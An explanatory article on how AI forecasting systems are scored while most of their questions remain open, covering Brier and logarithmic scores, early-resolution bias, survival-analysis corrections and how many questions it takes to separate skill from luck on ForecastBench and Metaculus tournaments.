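# Evaluating AI forecasting systems while most of their questions remain unresolved

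## What is being judged while an AI forecaster's questions are still open?

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems, today mostly large language models, to estimate the probability of future events. Given a question such as whether inflation will exceed 3% next month, the system returns a probability between 0% and 100%. People have long made such forecasts in tournaments and on public websites. Researchers compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal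 or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

While most of an AI forecaster's questions are open, any evaluation rests on an early part of its record. A system can answer a thousand questions in a day, but nobody can score an answer until the event happens or the deadline passes, which takes years for many questions. Evaluating the system sooner means using the questions that have already resolved or finding a substitute for the missing outcomes.

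### Questions and the systems that answer them

A forecasting question describes a possible future event and gives criteria for deciding whether it happened. One question from September 2025 was whether the CDC, the US public health agency, would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before 1 January 2026. A question resolves when its criteria settle it, usually as Yes or No, and is open until then. The bird flu question would resolve Yes on the day the count reached 10,000, or No at the deadline if it never did. Its horizon, the time between the forecast and the date by which the question must resolve, was about three months. Another question from the same month, on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, had a horizon of more than four years. Organisers annul the few questions whose criteria turn out to be faulty.

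A language model cannot answer such questions well from memory alone, because the relevant news is usually later than its stated knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data supposedly contain nothing. So a typical AI forecaster searches for news first. The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes the prompt it gives its own forecasting bots. The prompt contains the question, the resolution criteria, a summary of recent news and today's date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo. The last line of the reply is the probability.

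A single run of this procedure can go wrong, for instance if the model misreads a news item, so developers run it several times and combine the answers. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), its bots combine five forecasts into each one they submit. The company Cassi AI, whose system led the institute's ranking in July 2026, uses more steps. Its software breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, discards stale or irrelevant results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final number. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls the program around the models a "scaffold".

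Metaculus found that in the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A forecasting score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, search tools, prompt and aggregation method, as it stood on the day of the forecast, and may not apply to the same model in another product.

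### Two ways to score a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. A system that gives an event 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Evaluators average the scores over many questions.

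The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and zero is perfect. The two measures differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Stated probability of Yes | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Logarithmic, if Yes | Logarithmic, if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
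| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but under the logarithmic score a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens takes an infinite loss. Metaculus, which uses logarithmic scoring, reported in 2024 that one of its bots put 1% on "Rockstar" winning a music award when the median bot said 62%. The question resolved Yes, and the bot lost 383 points on it. The average difference between good and mediocre forecasters is perhaps 10 or 20 points a question.

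Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability of an event and f the probability that the forecaster states. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on f, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so any forecast other than p worsens the expected score. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30. Skill cannot reduce the second term, p(1 − p). Perfect forecasts of coin flips average 0.25 and perfect forecasts of 95% events average under 0.05, so a low Brier score may reflect easy questions as much as a good forecaster.

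A proper score can easily stop being proper when it is rescaled. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing its results on a more readable scale, the Brier Index, which is 100% times one minus the square root of the average Brier score. Always answering 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. The institute at first described the Index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), but withdrew the claim after a reader objected. The reader pointed out that for a single question the Index is 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome. On that measure the forecaster in the 70% example would do better to answer 100% (an expected 70 points) than 70% (58 points). The correction did not change the ranking, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher Index.

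### Why one outcome settles so little

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance occur. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, not of a single forecast. It is also only one part of forecasting skill. If half of all questions resolve Yes, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell which questions are more likely to resolve Yes.

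Events that a perfect forecaster gives a 20% chance still happen one time in five, so one such event doesn't show that a system's 20% forecast was wrong. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Any other forecast becomes a little more or less credible. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 80%, another gives it 60%, and an observer knows that one of them has the right probability but considers each equally likely to be the one. If the event happens, the observer should think there is a 57% chance that the first is right (0.8 divided by 1.4). An unlikely event that doesn't happen is even weaker evidence. A year without war barely helps to distinguish a forecaster who gave war a 2% chance from one who gave it 10%.

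Evidence about calibration therefore comes from large sets of resolved questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The analysis found that collective human forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. No single AI system has a resolved record nearly that large.

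### The two main live tests

A live test records forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Every two weeks the organisers release a new set of questions, which had 500 questions as of October 2025 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Software generates half of them from templates, using databases of conflict events, economic series, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One such question is whether there will be more riots in the Philippines over a given month than the recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and cover topics such as wars, elections and epidemics. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the two halves. To provide a human standard, in 2024 the organisers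 had 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answer questions from a set of 200. A new AI system enters the main ranking 50 days after its first forecasts.

Metaculus runs the other test, FutureEval, as a contest between bots and professionals. Outside developers enter their bots in a tournament that repeats every four months. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten paid forecasters with strong records, the Pros, answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The questions include numerical and multiple-choice ones, which ForecastBench has lacked. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the ten Pros into another, subtracts the Pro team's logarithmic score from the bot team's, and multiplies the result by 100. On a yes/no question, a result of −20 would mean, for example, that the bots gave 57% to the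 actual outcome when the Pros gave it 70%. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer season, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

FutureEval largely avoids long waits for results because its organisers pick questions that will resolve during the season or soon after. It therefore has no questions that take years to resolve. ForecastBench includes such questions, so most of its forecasts are still unscored.

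### Waiting ten years for a score

In the original design of ForecastBench, each database question required eight forecasts that differed only in their resolution date: 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days ahead. This is a sensible way to measure how accuracy changes with how far ahead the forecast is, but it means the answers arrive over a decade. Fifty days after a round, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts have come due. After a year, five of the eight have.

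According to conference slides by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), each system originally made about 11,250 forecasts per round, since half the questions then asked about pairs of events. About 10,000 of those forecasts concerned the databases, and only 2,500 of these could be scored by day 50. A system that took part every two weeks would have entered four rounds by then, and fewer than a fifth of its database forecasts would have come due, because the later rounds had less time to resolve. Market questions follow no such timetable, and one about Mars may stay open until 2030.

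The record had not changed much by April 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons and those from databases. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in showing the limits of AI forecasters, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.

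One option for evaluators who cannot wait is to score the questions that have already resolved. But questions that resolve early may differ from those that resolve late. For example, a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes on any day before then, but normally resolves No only at the deadline.

Evaluators can also compute a proxy score by comparing the system's forecast with a crowd forecast (the combined probability of many human forecasters) or with the price of a prediction-market contract. Karger and colleagues scored open market questions by the squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, reasoning that crowds tend toward the truth as resolution approaches. Such a score measures agreement with the crowd, so it favors a system that copies the crowd over one that forecasts more accurately.

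Evaluators can also test a system on questions that have already resolved, giving it only information from before a chosen date. This method, called retrodiction or backtesting, is vulnerable to leakage. If the outcome appears in the training data or on a web page edited after that date, the system's score partly reflects access to the answer.

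## Which questions resolve first, and what does that do to early scores?

In survival analysis, the statistical study of how long patients, machines or customers last, a case is censored if observation ends before anyone sees the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) defines right censoring, the usual form, as knowing only that the event had not happened up to a certain time. A patient still alive when a trial closes is censored, and so is a forecasting question still open when someone computes a score.

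Censoring is mostly harmless when questions resolve on fixed dates, whatever their outcomes. By 1 June, for example, a question about April's inflation figure has resolved and one about September's has not. An evaluator can score only the April question that day without favouring forecasters who lean towards Yes or No.

A question about whether an unscheduled event will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes early, but it can resolve No only at the deadline. For example, a Metaculus question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026. They took it in August 2021, so the question resolved Yes five years early. Before the deadline, all the resolved questions of this type are Yes, and the ones that will resolve No are still open. An evaluator who averages scores over resolved questions is therefore using a sample selected by outcome.

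ForecastBench's database questions ask about a stated date, so they resolve on schedule. Many of its market questions have no fixed resolution date. For example, the question about a human on Mars by 2030 can resolve before 2030 only as a Yes.

### A hundred questions, three months in

Suppose there are 100 independent questions of the form "Will X happen within a year?", and each event has a 20% chance of happening, with a constant risk of about 1.8% per month. An accurate forecaster answers 20% to every question and an alarmist answers 60%. After three months, an average of 5.4 questions have resolved (1 − 0.8^(1/4) = 0.054), all of them Yes. On those questions, the accurate forecaster's Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64 and the alarmist's is 0.4² = 0.16.

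| Day of scoring | Questions resolved | Accurate forecaster (20%) | Alarmist (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 5.4, all Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| After 6 months | 10.6, all Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Day before the deadline | about 20, all Yes | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Deadline | 100, of which 20 Yes | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Waiting doesn't correct the ranking until the very end, when 80 questions resolve No at once and the order reverses. Just before then, the wrong ranking looks better supported than it did in the third month, because it rests on 20 questions instead of five.

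The direction of the error depends on the wording. "Will the prime minister still be in office at the end of the year?" can resolve No on any day but Yes only at the deadline, so early scores on such questions favor forecasters who give low probabilities. If the question asks whether the prime minister will leave by then, early scores favor high probabilities. Either way, they favor forecasters who overestimate the chance of change. Metaculus' prompt includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo, which would lower a bot's score in an early ranking even if the advice is good.

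Regularly adding questions to a benchmark reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the organisers release 100 of these one-year questions at the start of every month. After 18 months, 700 questions have passed their deadlines, and 140 of those resolved Yes. About 114 newer questions have also resolved, all of them Yes. In total, 254 of the 814 resolved questions are Yes, or 31%, although the true probability was 20% throughout. The accurate forecaster appears to underestimate risk by 11 points, and a rival who answered 31% to everything would get a better Brier score (0.21 against 0.23). After three years the share of Yes has fallen to 23.5%, because the early Yes answers are now counted alongside 2,500 questions that have passed their deadlines.

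Lehmann (2025) named and measured the error in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. He first simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew each event's exact probability. At every date before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. He then analyzed all 2,018 resolved yes/no questions that Metaculus could supply in August 2024, which had 435,259 forecasts. Only 35 of these questions (1.7%) had a deadline still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of Yes at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points.

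That is a small shift, but Metaculus had been collecting questions for almost nine years by then. After 18 months, 14% of the resolved questions in the invented benchmark above are early ones. Most AI forecasting records are about that old, so the Metaculus figure probably understates their error wherever they include unscheduled questions.

### Why exaggeration pays

A similar problem arises in weather forecasting and economics. After a storm or a financial crash, the public asks who predicted it without checking how often the same people predicted storms or crashes that never came. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can penalize a good forecaster. In its simulation of a partly predictable quantity, one forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecast. Over all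 cases, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the good forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist.

The theorem behind this result concerns weights. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the score stops being proper. For a yes/no question with true probability p, let w₁ be the weight on a Yes outcome and w₀ the weight on a No. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is then

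w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

With equal weights, the best forecast is p, the event's probability. Scoring only the early resolutions in the example sets w₀, the weight on cases where the event doesn't happen, to zero. The best forecast is then 100% whatever p is, so by this measure even the alarmist's forecasts were too low. Sorting cases by the forecast, or by anything else known beforehand, doesn't cause this distortion.

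Lerch and colleagues also found that forecasters who exaggerate the chance of extreme events lose their advantage when outcomes are highly predictable. The same is true of early resolutions. A system that gives 95% to the few events that happen and 5% to the others will score well on the early Yes answers without exaggerating. But the wars, resignations and technical breakthroughs that people most want forecasts of are rarely that predictable.

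A scoring scheme can contain such weights unintentionally. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes the scoring of a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Competitors updated their forecasts daily until the event happened or the deadline passed. The organisers averaged the daily Brier scores within each question and then averaged across questions. A first-day forecast therefore determines the whole score for a question if the event happens that day, but only 1/365 of it if a one-year question runs to its deadline. In the 20% example, a competitor gets the best expected score by opening at about 64%. This distortion remains after every question has resolved.

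Lehmann, citing joint work with Yannick Hoga, points out that forecasters who care more about near-term scores have a reason to misreport their expectations on unscheduled events. An AI developer who wants to place well in the first months of a ranking has the same incentive. An evaluator can correct a biased sample afterwards, but not deliberately misreported forecasts.

### Waiting for the deadline

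The simplest remedy is to score a question only after the date by which any of its possible answers would be known. A twelve-month question that resolves Yes in month two is then not scored until month twelve. Lehmann recommends this filter and notes that Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the error. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same filter for tests on past questions, where a system may deduce the answer from the fact that the question has resolved.

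In survival analysis, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) propose the administrative Brier score in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*. At a given horizon, it counts only the cases that the researcher could have watched for that long, whether or not the event occurred. This requires a known cut-off for every case. Medical studies often lack one, for instance because patients move away, but every forecasting question has a release date and a deadline.

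The filter must use the deadline, not the date of resolution. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against grouping forecasts by how long the event actually took, because the short group would fill up with events that came sooner than anyone could reasonably expect, and the long group with events that came later. A comparison of accuracy at short and long range would then partly measure this sorting.

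With the filter, there is nothing to score for a year in the example, and nothing for a decade in a set of ten-year questions. The filter also discards real outcomes, 35 of them in Lehmann's data. Open questions provide evidence too. If 95 of 100 events have not happened after three months, that is evidence against a forecaster who gave each one a 60% chance of happening within the year.

### Scoring the time that has passed

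An evaluator can use that evidence by scoring whether each event happened within the first three months, which is already known for all 100, rather than within the year. The evaluator also has to convert the yearly forecasts to three-month ones. If the risk is constant, the accurate forecaster's 20% becomes 1 − 0.8^(1/4) = 5.4%, and the alarmist's 60% becomes 1 − 0.4^(1/4) = 20.5%. About 5.4 of the 100 events are expected to have happened by then. The accurate forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.051 and the alarmist's is 0.074. Lower is better, so the accurate forecaster is expected to score better nine months before the deadline.

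Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, turn this idea into a general method. They treat a forecast as a probability distribution over possible dates and censor it in the same way as the data, merging everything after the cut-off into a single outcome, "not yet". They then apply an ordinary proper score. When the cut-off varies at random, they average over the cut-offs that fit each observation. In their simulations, these scores ranked the true forecast first under several patterns of censoring. Some older methods, which compute their corrections from the forecast being tested, occasionally put a worse forecast ahead.

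The method needs a probability for each date, but most forecasters state only one, for the deadline. Filling in the rest by assuming constant risk can badly distort the scores. Suppose the events all depend on votes in month 11, and one system rightly gives them 60% while another gives them 20%. After three months nothing has happened, as expected. But the constant-risk conversion assigns the better system a forecast of 20.5% for those three months. That system therefore scores 0.042, which is worse than the other system's 0.003.

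Lehmann cites the US Geological Survey's 30-year earthquake probabilities for California, published in 2008, as an example of a forecast without dates. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the 30-year chance of a quake above 6.7 at less than 10%. Nobody can score the full forecasts before 2038 without assuming how the risk is spread over the 30 years, for example equally across each year. If the survey had published a probability for each year, anyone could have scored the forecasts at any time.

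This is easy to fix for AI systems, since forecasting ten dates instead of one takes little extra computation. ForecastBench already asks for forecasts at multiple dates on its database questions, but not on its market questions, the ones that can resolve early.

Jonkers and colleagues prove that, even with a complete set of dates, their score can identify the true forecast only over the period that somebody could have observed. Two systems that agree about the next three months but disagree about the following nine years get identical scores until the fourth month.

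### Weighting the cases that did finish

A third approach keeps the original one-year forecast and corrects the sample. If some questions have had a full year and others have not, those with a full record can stand in for the rest. In 1999 Erika Graf and colleagues built this idea into a version of the Brier score that survival analysts still use. For a horizon t, let f be the forecast probability that the event happens by then, and let G(u) be the share of cases that the researcher could watch for at least a time u. Each case contributes as follows, and the score is the average over all cases:

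| What the researcher saw | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| The event, at some time T no later than t | (1 − f)² / G(T) |
| No event by t | f² / G(t) |
| Observation ended before t with no event | 0 |

Dividing by G makes each completed case also represent similar cases whose outcomes were not observed. Statisticians call this inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting.

Suppose organisers released 100 of the 20% questions a year ago and another 100 three months ago. All 200 have had at least three months to resolve, so the roughly 10.9 Yes answers in the first three months each get a weight of 1. The 14.6 later Yes answers and the 80 No answers each get a weight of 2, because they all come from the older half of the questions, the only half that has had the full year. The weighted total is 40 Yes and 160 No, which matches the true 20% rate. Without the weights, Yes makes up 24% of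 the resolved questions.

Without the older set, no question has been open for a full year, so G(12 months) is zero and the formula divides by zero. The original example has no questions that resolved No, so there is nothing to weight upward. The method therefore can't evaluate one-year forecasts until the first batch of one-year questions reaches its deadline, and it can't evaluate forecasts about 2035 until 2035.

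The weights also depend on the assumption that the time available for observation is unrelated to the event, given the known features of each case. According to *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021), the score from 1999 is proper if censoring is unrelated to those features and the evaluator knows G exactly, but not in general. A benchmark breaks the first condition if its newer questions differ in kind from its older ones, because the older ones then stand in for questions they don't resemble.

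Kvamme and Borgan show how badly this can fail, using neural networks that predicted which customers of the music service KKBox would cancel. Their records stopped on 29 January 2017, so customers who hadn't cancelled by then were censored. One network handled these customers correctly. Another dropped them from its training data and overestimated cancellations, for the same reason that early resolutions overstate risk. With the standard weights, the biased network scored better than the correct one at long durations. More careful weights removed most of its lead, but not at the longest durations.

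Kvamme and Borgan attribute the problem to the network's inputs, which can reveal when a customer's record will end. If the evaluator estimates G separately for each customer, it becomes 1 or 0, the weights have no effect, and the score again ignores unfinished cases. A forecaster then gets the best score by treating the event as certain for anyone whose record is too short. Forecasting questions have visible release dates, so an evaluator who fits the weights too closely to each question would create the same problem.

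### What comes due first

Even if no question enters the score because of its answer, the early record consists of the questions with the shortest deadlines. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, the institute behind ForecastBench starts publishing a system's resolved forecasts after 14 days. At that point only the 7-day database forecasts have come due.

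In April 2026, Good Judgment observed that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards short horizons and databases. This applies most strongly to the preliminary ranking, which lists new systems before they enter the main one and scores only database questions. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it, but by mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one did. Good Judgment attributes the drop to noise in a small sample. It could equally reflect longer-horizon forecasts coming due, and the published totals don't distinguish between the two explanations.

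The mix of question types can change an order by itself. In the first human comparison on ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues scored 422 forecasts on database questions and 76 on market questions. The last column below shows what happens if every forecast, and not each type, counts the same:

| Forecaster | Database questions | Market questions | Types weighted equally | Forecasts weighted equally |
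|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.133 |

The public and the model tie if the two question types get equal weight, but the model is clearly better if every forecast counts equally, because it did well on the question type that made up 85% of the sample.

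Equal weighting keeps the database questions from dominating the score, but it makes the score depend heavily on a few market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted what had resolved by August 2026 from the superforecasters' round of July 2024. Of the 90 market questions, 57 had resolved, along with 521 database forecasts, so each resolved market question counts about nine times as much as a database forecast.

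Those 57 questions may also include some that resolved Yes early. To allow for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question, but this doesn't remove the effect of early Yes answers. If a question priced at 20% resolves Yes early, a system that said 60% gets 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48 and appears far better than the market. The size of this effect is unknown because the published totals don't include how many of the 57 resolved before their deadlines.

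Weighting the question types equally also doesn't correct for horizon. A system that has just entered the main ranking has database scores for horizons of up to 30 days. The superforecasters' scores reach a year, and their three-year forecasts don't resolve until July 2027. Rankings can change with horizon. On Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that some language models beat the market price when the event was further off, while the market was more accurate in the last hours because it absorbed breaking news faster. An early record made up of last-minute forecasts would rank the market first and leave out the longer horizons where those models did better.

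The simplest way to handle the mix of horizons and question types is to publish a separate score for each, leaving it blank where no questions have resolved. Giving short-horizon questions more weight can't make up for the missing scores unless skill on those questions carries over to long-horizon ones.

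## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Separate scores for each horizon and question type rest on fewer questions, and in a small sample a worse forecaster often comes out ahead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a 2023 simulation of a perfect forecaster competing against a noisy one, with a difference of 6.5% between them. The noisy forecaster won 24% of 50-question tournaments. If chance works the same way in longer tournaments, the noisy forecaster would still win about 5% of those with 270 questions.

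Fifty questions is not unusually few for a forecasting contest. The Metaculus Cup, in which top humans and AI systems compete each season, has about that many. In the season Alexander describes, humans took the first two places and an AI system from Preseen came third. Alexander called this a statistical dead heat, but a contest with 50 questions could easily produce the same result even if one side were clearly better.

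### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

Lu tested 12 language models on 334 Metaculus questions. OpenAI's o3 had an average Brier score of 0.135 and GPT-4.1 had 0.154, with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.014. A standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average over endless similar questions. If the two models had answered different questions, the gap of 0.019 would have had a standard error of 0.017, too large to rule out luck.

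But they answered the same questions, and much of the noise is common to both, since a surprising outcome hurts nearly every forecaster. A paired comparison removes the common part. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and then studies only the differences. The number of questions needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g² ≈ 7.85 × s² / g²

where g is the true average gap and s is the standard deviation of the per-question differences, a measure of how much they vary. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two forecasters are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power.

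A useful target is detecting a Brier gap of 0.02. In October 2025, that was the gap between GPT-4.5, then the best language model on ForecastBench, and the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. If s is 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 440 independent questions.

The right value of s depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. If they give an event probabilities a and b, and its true probability is p, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 2|a − b|√(p(1 − p)). An s of 0.15 corresponds to forecasts 15 points apart on even-odds events. Dominus compared superforecasters with the market price on 57 resolved ForecastBench questions and found an average Brier score gap of 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That implies a much lower s, about 0.065. The superforecasters had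 seen an earlier price for each question, which gave them reason to stay close to it. Two systems that do their own research would probably disagree more.

| True Brier gap | Questions needed if s = 0.065 | Questions needed if s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 21 | 110 |
| 0.02 | 83 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 330 | 1,770 |
| 0.005 | 1,330 | 7,070 |

It is harder to tell which of two forecasters is better when their forecasts are close, because the expected gap in their scores shrinks faster than the noise. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, one forecaster says 70% and the other says 60%. The expected Brier gap is only 0.01, s is 0.092, and detecting the difference takes about 660 questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) calls forecasting "an especially sample-hungry capability" because each question yields only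 one outcome.

### When one event decides many questions

These numbers assume that each question provides separate evidence. In practice an election can decide questions about cabinet posts, tariffs, exchange rates and court appointments all at once. If every pair of score differences has correlation r, then n questions are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, a number called the effective sample size. With r = 0.05, a weak correlation, 250 questions count as about 19. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here.

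Pairing also helps when questions are correlated, because the correlation that matters is between the differences in the two systems' scores. If both systems misjudge an election equally, the error cancels. But if one system expects a ceasefire to hold and the other doesn't, one of them will probably win most of the questions about aid deliveries, prisoner exchanges and border crossings, and 50 such wins may reflect a single correct judgement.

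Bosse and colleagues used software to write 1,499 questions and sorted them into 12 topics. Regulation was the largest, with 337 questions, and another 121 concerned diplomacy over the Gaza war. If the correlation were 0.05 within each topic and zero between topics, the whole set would be equivalent to about 150 independent questions. A language model that compared pairs of questions from the same topic rated only 2% of the pairs as quite similar. The questions therefore aren't rewordings of one another, but they can still depend on the same event. The US government shutdown of late 2025, for example, stopped the collection of data that one of the questions needed, and it could have affected any other question that relied on official figures.

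Metaculus gives some questions in its bot tournament less weight to account for related outcomes. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the top ten bots would have been the same without the weights, with only the eighth and tenth swapping places.

Reusing a question set creates a similar dependence between experiments. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting won all eight times. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, that would happen once in 256 tries. But all eight used the same questions, as Metaculus points out, so a few questions that happened to suit longer reasoning could have helped the higher setting in several comparisons.

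### What ForecastBench's waiting periods buy

ForecastBench bases its waiting periods on how long rankings take to stabilize. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a new system on the preliminary ranking once at least 225 database questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. The system enters the main ranking after 50 days.

The 50-day rule comes from the institute's own stability analysis. According to Dominus's summary, the correlation between system rankings on market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. After 50 days, about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there, compared with 25% by chance, so the early ranking is informative but not settled. Stable rankings can still be wrong, since an early and a later ranking that are both based mostly on short-horizon questions can agree without showing which systems are better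 at long horizons.

By day 50, a system that enters every round has about 1,500 resolved database forecasts, made up of the 7-day forecasts from four rounds and the 30-day forecasts from two. If the correlation is 0.05 within each of these six groups and zero between them, the 1,500 forecasts are equivalent to about 110 independent questions. With an s of 0.15, that is enough to detect a gap of 0.04 but not one of 0.02. Assuming zero correlation between groups is optimistic, since the 7-day and 30-day forecasts from one round concern the same data series.

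The preliminary ranking rests on much less evidence, because its first 225 outcomes all come from one week and may be correlated. Share prices, for instance, tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.05, the 225 provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. The institute nevertheless wrote in July 2026 that its analysis suggests these early results are robust. One reason for caution is that the number of Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters fell from four to one within about a month in spring 2026.

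### Six seasons of bots against professionals

FutureEval's comparison of the ten-bot team with the ten Pros uses a paired design, and Metaculus publishes its uncertainty. Negative numbers mean that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
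| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer interval follows from the p-value Wilson gives, 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 would appear 93.5% of the time.

Metaculus counts a season as a clear win for the Pros when the whole interval lies below zero, which happened in three of the first four seasons. Metaculus notes that a constant score of −15 would fit all four, although the bots seem to have got worse between late 2024 and mid-2025. A constant score cannot explain the improvement by spring 2026, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart.

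Spring's interval is less than half as wide as the one from the second quarter of 2025, although the two seasons had almost the same number of questions (99 and 93). The standard deviation per question fell from about 42 points to 18, probably because the bots' forecasts moved closer to the Pros'. Even so, if the Pros' true advantage is 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,660 questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take more than five years, and developers would replace the bots many times in that time.

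Smaller comparisons within a season provide even weaker evidence. In spring the bots scored 3.47 points better than the Pros on numerical questions and 5.02 worse on multiple-choice ones, but there were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the split. Among the bots, 297 questions were too few to distinguish the top ten from one another. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 on a scale that measures each forecaster against the field, and a typical interval was about 8.5 points wide.

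The Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, and two equal teams would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. Counting wins this way gives a much clearer result, but it leaves out their size, and the bots' wins were often larger. It also rewards exaggeration. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 90% beats one who says 80% four times out of five, yet has the worse expected score.

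### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

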